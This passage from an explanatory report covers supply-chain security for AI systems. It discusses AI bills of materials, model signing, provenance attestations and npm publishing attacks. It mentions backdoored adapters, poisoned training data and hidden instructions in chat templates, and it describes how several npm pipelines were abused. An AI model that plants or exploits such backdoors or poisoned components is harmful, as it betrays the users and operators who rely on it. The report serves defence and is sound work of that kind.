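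The remaining failures concern behaviour. A component's name, version, origin and hash don't describe what it does, such as whether a package steals passwords or an adapter gives a false refund address after a certain phrase. The retailer could record all of these details correctly for the backdoored adapter and even attach the results of a security test, but the results would show only how the adapter behaved on the inputs the testers tried. Adding more fields won't solve this, so the retailer has to examine the component itself or limit the damage it can do.

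## Bills of materials extended to AI models and data

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an SBOM that also covers models, datasets and other AI components. It would give the retailer standard fields for its base model, its adapter and whatever it knows about their training data. Cybersecurity agencies have agreed on what an AIBOM should contain, and both main SBOM formats can describe a model. Getting the information is harder, because model publishers often don't provide it and some keep it secret.

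### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of experts from the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on May 12, 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. It uses the name "SBOM for AI" instead of AIBOM. The elements are voluntary, and they come on top of the ordinary minimum elements for software, so the chatbot's packages still need their usual entries. The group sorted the new elements into seven clusters:

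| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself, including its author, version, signature and generating tool | The date of the last update |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, data flows, inputs, outputs and intended use | The path of a customer's message from the website to the model |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limitations | The base model and its revision |
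| Datasets | 10 | The data behind each model | The conversations used to train the adapter |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | PyTorch, and a link to a list of the server's hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy information and known vulnerabilities | A filter on the chatbot's answers |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Resistance to manipulation, and uptime |

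That makes 50 elements, although *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 policy memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts 48. The working group considered adding an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help a company judge how much damage a compromised agent could do. It left the element out, partly because different countries may address autonomy in their safety rules.

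The system-level cluster is useful for products that don't contain a model. If the retailer used a model on another company's servers, it would have no weights to hash, but it could still record the outside service and the data it sends there. The cluster has no element for the chatbot's built-in instructions, so an AIBOM could include every element on the list and still not show that somebody had changed the refund policy in those instructions.

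### Model and dataset elements

Seven of the 13 model elements identify the model: its name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. The identifier can be a purl, a CPE or a commit hash, and the AIBOM's author should include every identifier the model has. The producer element can have several entries, because one company may have trained the original model and another fine-tuned it.

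The hash element partly settles whether weights count as code. Its definition repeats CISA's phrase "executable component artifact", but its example is a hash of the weights, the model file or another model-related artifact, so a supplier can hardly argue that weights are outside its scope. However, the element doesn't clearly require a hash for every file. The retailer could record the hash of its weights, leave out the configuration and the chat template, and reasonably believe that it had complied.

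The other six model elements describe the model:

- The description covers the model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. It also covers the packages and frameworks the model depends on.
- The model properties include its architecture and number of parameters.
- The input-output properties include the type of data, the context length (how much text the model can process at once) and the tokenizer.
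- The training properties cover the methods used at every stage of training, from the initial training to later fine-tuning.
- The licence element also specifies whether the weights, architecture, data or training process are open.
- The external references are links to model cards, research papers and other documentation.

Lineage is the most useful of these for tracing an attack. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, a company could search its AIBOMs for products built on that model's descendants, even though the descendants' names and hashes differ from the original's. The search would be easier if lineage had its own element instead of sharing one with capabilities and limitations.

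The dataset elements could help with a different kind of warning. Suppose researchers discover that somebody planted 250 poisoned documents in a public dataset. The retailer would want to know whether its model's developer trained on that dataset, and on which version of it. An ordinary SBOM has no field for this. The G7 list has ten:

| Dataset element | What to record |
|---|---|
| Name | The dataset's public name |
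| Description | Its purpose, such as initial training, fine-tuning or evaluation |
| Content | Its subject matter and file format |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the dataset file |
| Provenance | Who created it, where the data came from, and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it |
| Statistical properties | Figures such as averages and ranges, where relevant |
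| Sensitivity | Whether it contains personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive data |
| Dependency relationship | The tools used to make it, and any dataset it derives from |
| Licence | The terms for using it |

A matching hash would show that the model's developer had listed the poisoned version of the dataset, but not that the model had learned the backdoor, since that depends on the rest of the training. The absence of a match would be weak evidence of safety, because the developer might have collected the same web pages itself or used a copy with a few lines removed.

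### File formats and loading code

None of the 50 elements specifically covers the serialisation format of a model's weights or the code that runs when a program loads the model. Three elements come close. The hash identifies a file but doesn't reveal its format. The model description can include packages the model depends on, and the infrastructure cluster covers frameworks such as PyTorch, but neither mentions Python files in the model's own repository. The list does include the file format of datasets, with JSON and XML as examples.

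This is a serious omission for tracing malicious models. Suppose two of the retailer's products use the same weights, one from a pickle file and the other from a safetensors file. Only the pickle file could run an attacker's commands. The two products' AIBOMs could be identical except for the hash. If the retailer decided to stop using pickle files, it couldn't find the affected products by searching its AIBOMs and would have to check the model files themselves.

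Two fields would easily fill the gap, one for the format of each weights file and one for any custom code the loader must run. The working group describes its list as open to expansion, and an AIBOM's author can add these fields today, but other companies' tools won't recognise them until somebody standardises the names.

### A record for the chatbot's base model

CycloneDX has a component type called "machine-learning-model", which includes a structured model card. Version 1.7 became an Ecma standard in December 2025. The record below is a shortened CycloneDX entry for the chatbot's base model. The model is invented, and a real revision and hash would be much longer.

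```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "Example Labs",
  "name": "example-labs/chat-7b",
  "version": "4be1c09a",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-labs/chat-7b@4be1c09a",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7d3f52c8" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-labs/chat-7b-base"
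    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-generation",
      "architectureFamily": "transformer"
    }
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "retailer:weights-format", "value": "safetensors" },
    { "name": "retailer:custom-code", "value": "none" }
  ]
}
```

The version is the commit hash that the retailer has pinned, and the purl repeats it so that other tools can look it up. The pedigree names the parent model. The last two entries, for the file format and loading code, are the retailer's own additions. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, which defines official names for extra AI properties, has no name for either. It does have names for a model's quantisation and the text of its chat template. The retailer could record the template and later compare it with the one its servers were using.

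The official property names aren't yet consistent. The taxonomy's table lists the fine-tuning method as "tune_method", but the example below it uses "tuning_method". Two suppliers following the same page could therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss the other.

The record lists no training datasets because the imaginary publisher hasn't disclosed any. The official example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* links a text-to-speech model to a separate record for its training data. The format also has a compositions section, where the author can mark an inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown. The retailer should mark its own as incomplete so that readers don't assume there were no datasets worth listing.

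SPDX has been able to describe models since version 3.0, released in April 2024. It groups its fields into profiles, each for a particular purpose. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped to develop the AI and Dataset profiles, the working group considered 103 possible fields and required only a few of those it kept, so that real projects could fill them in. The AI profile has 20 fields, five of them required, and the Dataset profile has 18, six of them required.

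The two formats arrange the same facts differently:

| Fact about the base model | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a model | Type "machine-learning-model" | An AIPackage whose primary purpose is "model" |
| Exact release | version | packageVersion |
| Source | publisher and purl | originatedBy, suppliedBy and downloadLocation |
| Parent model | An ancestor inside the model's record | A relationship between two records |
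| Licence | licenses | Relationships to a declared and a concluded licence |
| Known problems | technicalLimitations and ethicalConsiderations | limitation, knownBias and safetyRiskAssessment |

SPDX stores most connections as separate relationships, which suits a model with a complicated lineage. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require each model to have exactly one declared licence, which its publisher states, and one concluded licence, which the author of the SPDX document believes applies. The two can differ, for example if a user uploads a modified model under terms that the original licence doesn't allow.

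The official AIBOM examples in both formats omit the model's file hash, which an incident responder needs. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal record for a sentiment-detection model includes the energy used for each prediction but lacks a file hash and the two licence relationships. CycloneDX's text-to-speech example has an error rate, three fairness assessments and a list of suitable users, but no hash for the model. Both formats can store hashes, so whoever wrote the examples chose to leave them out. A developer who copied these examples would have a good description of a model but could not use it to check that a particular file was that model.

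*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that neither format cryptographically ties its AI records to the weights and training data they describe. It proposes signed records instead.

SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026, for testing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updated AI and Dataset profiles with more information on provenance, and new profiles for services, hardware and operations. Rajbahadur and colleagues had interviewed ten practitioners about what an AIBOM should contain. The only topics the practitioners raised that version 3.0 couldn't represent were configuration and deployment, and the proposals for 3.1 include fields for both.

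### How complete generated AIBOMs are

A field in a bill of materials can be left empty. The largest test of this so far is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, a July 2026 study from the University of Alabama. The researchers collected the public records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept those with more than 100 downloads. They then ran OWASP's generator on each to make a CycloneDX AIBOM, producing 97,940 in total. The generator uses the information available in a model's repository, such as its metadata, model card and configuration, and the researchers did not fill any gaps.

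The generator also gives each AIBOM a completeness score out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and calculates the points for each one:

Points for a category = (fields filled ÷ fields in the category) × weight of the category

It adds up the points and multiplies the total by a penalty factor. An AIBOM loses 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are. It loses another 5% if five or more important fields are missing.

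The mean score was 54.31. The averages for the five categories show where the points came from:

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

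A 5% penalty reduces 57.0 to about 54.2, slightly below the reported mean. This suggests that all but a few of the AIBOMs received the penalty.

The score makes the records look better than they are, because many of the points are automatic. The generator itself fills in the required fields, which are the basic structure of a CycloneDX file, such as the format's name and a serial number. An AIBOM with the lowest observed share in every category would score 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty, and 46.6 was the lowest score in the study. The average score was less than eight points higher, and the highest was only 68.7.

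Individual fields give a clearer picture:

| Information | AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and purl | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training or model settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The retailer could usually find out which model it had and the terms of use. It would be much less likely to find out whether a warning about poisoned training data applied to that model. Suppose a company has 100 products whose models were all trained on the poisoned dataset. If their AIBOMs were like those in the study, only about 39 would list any datasets, and those lists might not include the poisoned one.

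The generator probably caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 AIBOMs had an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or training information, although some publishers surely discuss these on their model cards. The researchers acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. A better tool might raise the model-card figure well above 19.51%, but it couldn't fill in information that publishers never recorded.

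The sample is biased. It covers only about 3% of the models on Hugging Face, and 84% of the sampled models generate text. Models with 100 downloads or fewer may well have worse documentation, while private company models may have fuller records than a tool can collect from a public page.

### Completeness, accuracy and safety

The generator checks whether a field is filled in, not whether its contents are useful or true. Almost every AIBOM in the Alabama study had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had meaningful content, and the rest were placeholders.

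False information raises the score as much as true information. Filling every model-card field of an average AIBOM with invented text would raise its total before penalties from 57.0 to about 81.2. Attackers can also copy genuine documentation. An AIBOM generator would have extracted much the same description from the fake Privacy Filter repository as from OpenAI's real one.

A high score isn't evidence of a trustworthy source either. Many of the 269 AIBOMs that shared the top score were for GGUF files, often compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen that other users had uploaded. Those copies may be safe, but researchers have hidden instructions in the chat templates of GGUF files, and a hidden instruction wouldn't change the completeness score.

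The study doesn't report how many AIBOMs included file hashes, though hashes would matter more for security than most of the fields it counted. Without a hash, a company couldn't confirm that the model it was running was the one described in the AIBOM, even if the AIBOM was detailed enough to score 90.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) states that it defines no enforcement mechanism for verifying whether a bill of materials is accurate or complete. A recipient can check some facts by hashing the weights or comparing the architecture with the configuration file. These methods can't verify claims about training data, because the weights contain no readable list of that data.

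### Why the records stay empty

Documentation takes time, and the people who would benefit are often at another company. A machine learning engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that "we usually deprioritize documentation", and that they then spent a lot of time explaining what nobody had written down. Automation helps only partly. In a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, researchers could fill 40% of the AIBOM fields for other companies' models from websites and APIs. The other 60% would need manual work or information from the model's developer.

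Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note in *Driving AI Transparency* that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. This information is therefore missing mostly for the most widely used models. Secrecy may protect a developer's investment, but it leaves customers unable to tell whether a warning about a dataset affects them.

In other cases, nobody knows the answer. A company that downloads a dataset may have no record of which websites it came from or how earlier owners filtered it. Even a seemingly simple field like country of origin can be impossible to fill, because a large dataset may combine material from dozens of countries. Models that several strangers have fine-tuned and merged have the same problem.

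Friedman and Leiserson want AIBOMs to include these fields anyway, with an explicit entry when the information is missing. If the base model's publisher refused to name its datasets, the retailer would record that refusal. A buyer could then tell whether a supplier had asked and got no answer or had never asked. If many buyers objected to the refusal, the publisher might reconsider.

So far few buyers seem to be applying that pressure. Friedman and Leiserson describe the market signals for AIBOMs as immature and blame this partly on the lack of an agreed minimum. Customers don't know exactly what to request, suppliers may receive a different questionnaire from every customer, and toolmakers don't know which fields to support, so each group has a reason to wait for the others. Friedman and Leiserson are arguing as supporters of AIBOMs and did not survey buyers, but their account fits the Alabama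 results, because a customer gains little from requesting a document that is mostly placeholders.

The memo argues that the G7 list doesn't solve this, because a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum and elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. For example, one supplier might list a single input filter under that heading, while another might attach a 40-page policy. The memo also criticises the G7 agencies for not basing the list on broad input from industry and other users.

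Their own starting point is shorter, with 21 fields for policymakers to consider:

| Subject | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version or date, location | Name, version, identifiers |
| Integrity | A hash or equivalent | A hash or equivalent |
| Terms | Licence, sensitivity | Licence |
| Origin | Supplier, creator, original sources, lineage, country, processing history | Supplier, original developer, lineage |
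| Documentation | None in the list | Links to model cards and evaluations |

Separating the supplier from the original developer would help the retailer if it used a quantised copy of a well-known model, because the AIBOM would show both the company that trained the model and the third party that compressed it. But like the G7's list, the shorter list has no field for the serialisation format or for code that runs during loading. It also postpones adding a field for the model's role, which would distinguish a base model from an adapter.

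To increase supply and demand together, the memo proposes that a group of developers, buyers, security specialists and government agencies agree on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials, while governments set a timetable for requiring them. In the meantime, buyers could require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their models and datasets and to answer questions about it. The retailer could then ask its chatbot supplier whether any product contains a particular model, without first agreeing on a format for the answer.

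That would be quicker to introduce than a full AIBOM, and it would let suppliers keep their trade secrets. But the retailer would have to take the supplier's word for the answer and ask again after every new warning. With the AIBOM itself, the retailer could search immediately. Some suppliers may already have the necessary records, since Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to make AIBOMs for internal use.

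### Connecting an AIBOM to other tools

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. It recommends connecting the SBOM to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

Those connections already exist for the chatbot's packages. But the retailer could connect a perfect AIBOM for its model to a vulnerability database and still get no warning, because malicious models usually have no CVE. The G7's element for known vulnerabilities is a link to a database or the provider's security page, which helps only if somebody publishes warnings about models there. To be searchable, a warning would have to include the model's exact revision and file hashes. Preferably, it would also name any known models derived from it.

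An AIBOM also describes a system at one moment. Friedman and Leiserson point out that it can't fully capture the behaviour of AI systems that retrieve outside data, call tools or start other agents as they work. If the retailer let its chatbot install skills from a public registry, the chatbot could install a malicious one while answering a customer, hours after the retailer generated its AIBOM.

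## Signatures and provenance records for packages and models

Anyone can write an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) that names a famous company as a model's producer. If that company signs its models, anyone who downloads them can check that the files came from the company and that nobody has altered them since. A provenance attestation adds a signed statement of who built an artifact, what they built it from, and how. Neither a signature nor an attestation is evidence that the artifact is harmless. In several attacks in 2026, a project's own release pipeline published malware with valid provenance.

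### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). A model usually consists of several files, and OMS covers them all with one signature:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. (This is a different kind of manifest from requirements.txt.)
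3. It signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
5. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or unlisted, the software refuses to load the model.

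Suppose somebody has changed the chat template of the chatbot's base model since the publisher signed it. With shortened hashes, the comparison would look like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the retailer's server |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 51c0a6e2 | 51c0a6e2 |
| model.safetensors | 7d3f52c8 | 7d3f52c8 |
| tokenizer.json | a92e10b7 | a92e10b7 |
| chat_template.jinja | 08b4f35d | e617c924 |

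The retailer's server would reject the model even though the weights are intact. The attacker can't update the manifest to match the new template, because any change would invalidate the signature. A single signature over the manifest also prevents the attacker from combining the current weights with an older template that the publisher once signed, which would be possible if each file had its own signature.

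According to OpenSSF, OMS works with ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and so has no permanent key for an attacker to steal. A public log records the signature.

The user still has to decide whose signature to accept. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed that repository under their own identity, and a program that accepted any valid signature would have loaded it. Old signatures also stay valid, so somebody who controls a repository could put back an earlier signed version with a known problem. The retailer should therefore pin the revision as well.

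### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It is less clear how far Google's Kaggle has adopted OMS. OpenSSF says OMS is integrated into Kaggle but also describes experiments there to make signing easier, and HiddenLayer says Kaggle is still adopting it.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that valid signatures were rare on Hugging Face and that requiring signatures led to almost universal signing. This suggests that hubs could increase signing more by requiring it than by offering better tools and waiting for publishers to use them.

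Even if every large company signed its models, those signatures would not cover many popular files. Fine-tuning, merging and quantising all change the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new version has to sign it, and the retailer has to decide whether to trust that person.

### Why training is harder to attest than compiling

A package's provenance attestation typically names the source repository and the automated workflow that built the release. npm creates these attestations automatically for packages that use its Trusted Publishing feature, generally available since July 2025. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally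 available* (2025) notes that packages from private repositories can't have provenance.

Attestations are useful against an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package directly, as happened to LiteLLM in March. The attacker's version would have no attestation from the official pipeline, so users could reject it if the project normally published attestations and the users' software required them.

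A developer with the same source code and tools can often check compiled software by repeating the build in minutes and getting an identical file. Repeating the training of a large model could cost millions of dollars, and the training data may be secret. Even with the same data, the result usually differs slightly, because training uses random numbers and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. An outsider therefore can't confirm a training record by repeating the training and comparing hashes.

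Developers write their own training scripts. If a script can run any code on the machine that produces the attestation, it may be able to falsify the attestation. The attestation is reliable only if something outside the developer's control observes the training.

### AIBoMGen

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, address this by not letting developers run their own code. On their platform, a developer submits a dataset, a base model and training settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records:

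- hashes of the dataset and the base model
- settings such as the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the data)
- the container image and the computing resources used
- hashes of the trained model, its performance figures and the logs

It puts the hashes in a signed attestation and produces a signed AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both documents and upload a file to see whether its hash matches the record. If the retailer bought a model trained this way, it could detect whether the supplier had swapped the weights after training or edited the AIBOM to name a different dataset.

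The AIBoMGen paper reports that its platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. That follows from the use of hashes and signatures, but the paper's security evaluation is an analysis of possible threats and doesn't report how many altered files were tested or how many the platform caught.

On a machine with a consumer graphics card, producing an AIBOM took about 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to the shortest jobs, which took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% to the longest, which took just under four minutes. Hashing the files of a large language model would take much longer, but so would training it, so the percentage added would probably remain small.

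The larger limitation is that AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression (predicting a number) on images and tables, using the TensorFlow framework, so it couldn't have trained the retailer's language model or adapter. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

Users must also trust the platform's operator, who holds the only signing key. A thief with that key could forge records for models the platform never trained. An attacker who escaped from a training container might falsify a record, and a flaw in the login system could give an outsider access. The researchers suggest a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would at least separate its operator from the companies selling the models.

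The platform checks that a dataset has a valid structure, but it can't detect poisoned examples that are correctly formatted. It would record the hash of a poisoned dataset and sign the backdoored model trained on it. The recorded hash would help only once researchers had identified the dataset as poisoned.

### Linked records and hardware

TAIBOM, the framework from Safronov and colleagues, covers more than the training job. It keeps separate signed records for the training data, training code, weights, configuration and the software that runs the model, and links them. If a training library turned out to be vulnerable, a company could follow the links to the weights trained with it.

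A signed record may be only its signer's account of what happened. AIBoMGen avoids relying on such an account by running the training itself. TAIBOM looks for poisoning by comparing dataset hashes, which can reveal that somebody changed a dataset after its owner recorded it, but not that the dataset was already poisoned. Safronov and colleagues caution that a "trusted" component isn't necessarily secure.

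Other projects rely on hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what is running there. As Vandendriessche and colleagues describe them, Atlas uses Intel's version to log the steps of training and using a model, and Laminator uses such environments to attest to a model's properties. AICert uses a security chip to tie a fine-tuning job's settings and dataset hashes to the resulting weights, but only for jobs that run in one predefined container.

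Hardware could eventually let developers run their own training code with less trust in the platform's operator. Users would have to trust the chip maker instead, and Intel's protected environments have a history of vulnerabilities that leak information. A hardware-backed attestation would still be valid if the model had been trained on poisoned data.

### The npm package with valid provenance

On August 28, 2026, an outsider published ten malicious versions of the npm package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen without stealing a maintainer's password or publishing token. The package generates code that web applications use to communicate with online services. It has about 150,000 downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*.

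*@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) traces the attack to the project's release workflow. The workflow started whenever somebody posted a particular comment on a pull request (a proposed code change), and it didn't check whether the commenter belonged to the project. It then fetched the proposed code and installed its dependencies in a job that was allowed to publish to npm. The attacker opened two pull requests and posted the comment, which ran their code with permission to publish.

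The ten compromised versions appeared within 21 minutes, and npm's "latest" label pointed to one of them. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The provenance correctly named the project's repository and its usual release workflow, but it did not show that the maintainers hadn't approved the code.

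Comparing version 0.5.4 with earlier releases would have revealed more. It was about 5.7 MB, roughly 136 times the size of version 0.5.3, and matched no reviewed release in the source repository. Wiz's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) identifies the malware as an updated version of Miasma, the worm that had spread across npm until early June.

A similar failure occurred in May, when attackers compromised TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* reports that all the maintainers used two-factor authentication, and that the project had Trusted Publishing and signed provenance for every release. The attackers still obtained a legitimate short-lived publishing token by using code in a copy of the project's repository. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER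 Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised package with valid provenance.

In one case, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages shipped a worm that stole credentials, and their provenance contained a usable warning. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm checked the filename of the release workflow but accepted the workflow from any branch of the repository. The attacker used a throwaway branch instead of the protected main branch. The provenance recorded the branch, but nobody checked it. Software that accepted only releases from the main branch could have rejected the packages.

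A release pipeline attests to whatever it builds. An attacker who can change the code that enters the pipeline, or start the pipeline with different code, can therefore get an authentic signature on a harmful artifact. This is also how LiteLLM's official pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0 in October.

Signatures on weights have the same limit. Suppose an honest company unknowingly trains its model on 250 poisoned documents, which implant a backdoor, and then signs the weights. The retailer can verify that the company released those exact weights, but the signature doesn't show whether they contain a backdoor. A criminal who publishes a backdoored adapter can sign it too. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, the signature helps the retailer find other models from the same publisher, which may also need checking.

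### The flaw in Trusted Publishing

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a way to publish new versions of other people's npm packages by taking over an abandoned repository name. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that npm identified a trusted repository by its owner and name. GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same even if the owner renames the repository, and includes it in its identity tokens, but npm didn't check that number.

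If a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the trusted repository, its old name could become available. An attacker could then create a repository under that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and receive a credential to publish the package. This worked only if nobody had yet published a version of the package from the trusted repository, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

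Bloom tested the attack on its own package and found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. A malicious release would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That repository would have had the maintainer's old repository name, so a user comparing the two names would have noticed nothing wrong. Reused model names on Hugging Face cause the same confusion.

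GitHub, which owns npm, already knew that reused names were dangerous. In April, GitHub (2026) announced it would add permanent numbers to the identity that its workflows present to cloud services, because the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access to the old owner's resources. Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. It is not known whether criminals used the flaw. Under the fix, a new Trusted Publishing configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes a version with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether this also applies to configurations that had published before the change.

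### Checks before release

npm has made several changes that would have interfered with the August attack. It now rejects publishing tokens from workflows that a comment started. It also offers staged publishing, in which the pipeline submits a release and a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that the maintainer can approve the release only after a malware scan has finished.

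Staged publishing would have left the August versions waiting for approval, unless a maintainer had approved them by mistake. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, staged publishing is the default for configurations created after September 3, 2026, but maintainers can still permit direct publishing, and older configurations work as before. Projects that publish with tokens can choose a kind that only submits releases for approval. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that a thief could still use one of these tokens to move labels such as "latest" to a different version.

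Version 12 of npm also protects users after a malicious release by blocking packages' installation scripts unless the user has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block includes build steps that npm used to run automatically even for packages without an explicit script. The August malware used both installation scripts and these automatic build steps. The new default doesn't stop code that runs when a program imports a package.

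### Checks before installation and deployment

The retailer can't control how other projects publish their software, but it can decide what its own machines install and load:

| Attack | Pinned version or revision | Three-day wait for new releases | Signature or provenance from the expected publisher | List of approved models, with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The August npm package | Stops it until the developer updates the pin | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't cover packages |
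| Weights replaced by a thief with a stolen hub token | Stops it | Stops it only if somebody notices in time | Stops it, unless the thief can also sign | Stops it |
| Different weights under a deleted account's name | Stops it | Stops it only if somebody notices in time | Stops it | Stops it |
| An adapter backdoored by its own publisher | Doesn't stop it | Probably doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the review finds the backdoor |

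The wait is most useful for packages. Wiz reports that the August versions were available for about three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them, and the malicious LiteLLM releases too. It is less dependable for models. The fake Qwen2 model had already been on Hugging Face for three days when ModelShield flagged it, and a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed for years.

If the retailer accepted only models signed by their publishers, it would have few to choose from. It can instead scan and test a model, save a copy, and sign that copy with its own key. Its servers would then load only models with that signature, which would show that the retailer had reviewed those exact files. This is more useful than knowing who uploaded them.

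The server has to check every file before loading any of them, and then load those same local copies. If it downloads the model again, the hub could supply different files.

An enforced list would also catch any model a developer added without telling anybody, which an SBOM can miss. The chatbot would fail to start until somebody reviewed the model and added it to the list, so the list would include every model that the retailer's servers can load. It wouldn't cover models the chatbot reaches through another company's online service, or models on developers' laptops unless those machines enforce the same rule.

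Coding agents make it harder to rely on developers to follow such rules by hand. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw. The retailer could require all its machines to install packages through an internal registry that enforces the wait and rejects unapproved versions, whether a person or an agent requests them.

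## What the law requires and what an incomplete inventory costs

Companies can decide for themselves how strictly to check packages and models, but some laws make them document what they ship and report attacks. As of December 2026, the main rules differ in legal force:

| Rule | Binding? | What it asks for | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | An SBOM, and reports of attacks on products | Reports since September 11, 2026; the rest from December 11, 2027 |
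| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Technical documentation and protection against poisoning | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Documentation of the model and its training | Since August 2, 2025 |
| US medical-device law | Yes | An SBOM with the application to sell a device | Since March 2023 |
| US federal procurement | No general SBOM duty | Whatever each agency decides to request | Since January 2026 |
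| India's CERT-In guidelines | Guidance | Several bills of materials, including an AIBOM | In effect |
| CISA's and the G7's minimum elements | No | An SBOM, with extra elements for AI | Published in 2026 |

None of the binding rules requires an AIBOM by name, though the AI Act asks for much of the same information.

### The SBOM duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, from phone apps to video doorbells, if a company supplies them commercially in the EU. Medical devices and motor vehicles have their own rules.

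Annex I, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to document their products' components in an SBOM, using a widely adopted format that other programs can process. The SBOM only has to list the top-level dependencies. This is weaker than CISA's voluntary rule, which includes transitive dependencies. A manufacturer could meet the legal minimum and still leave out a malicious package that one of its listed packages had installed.

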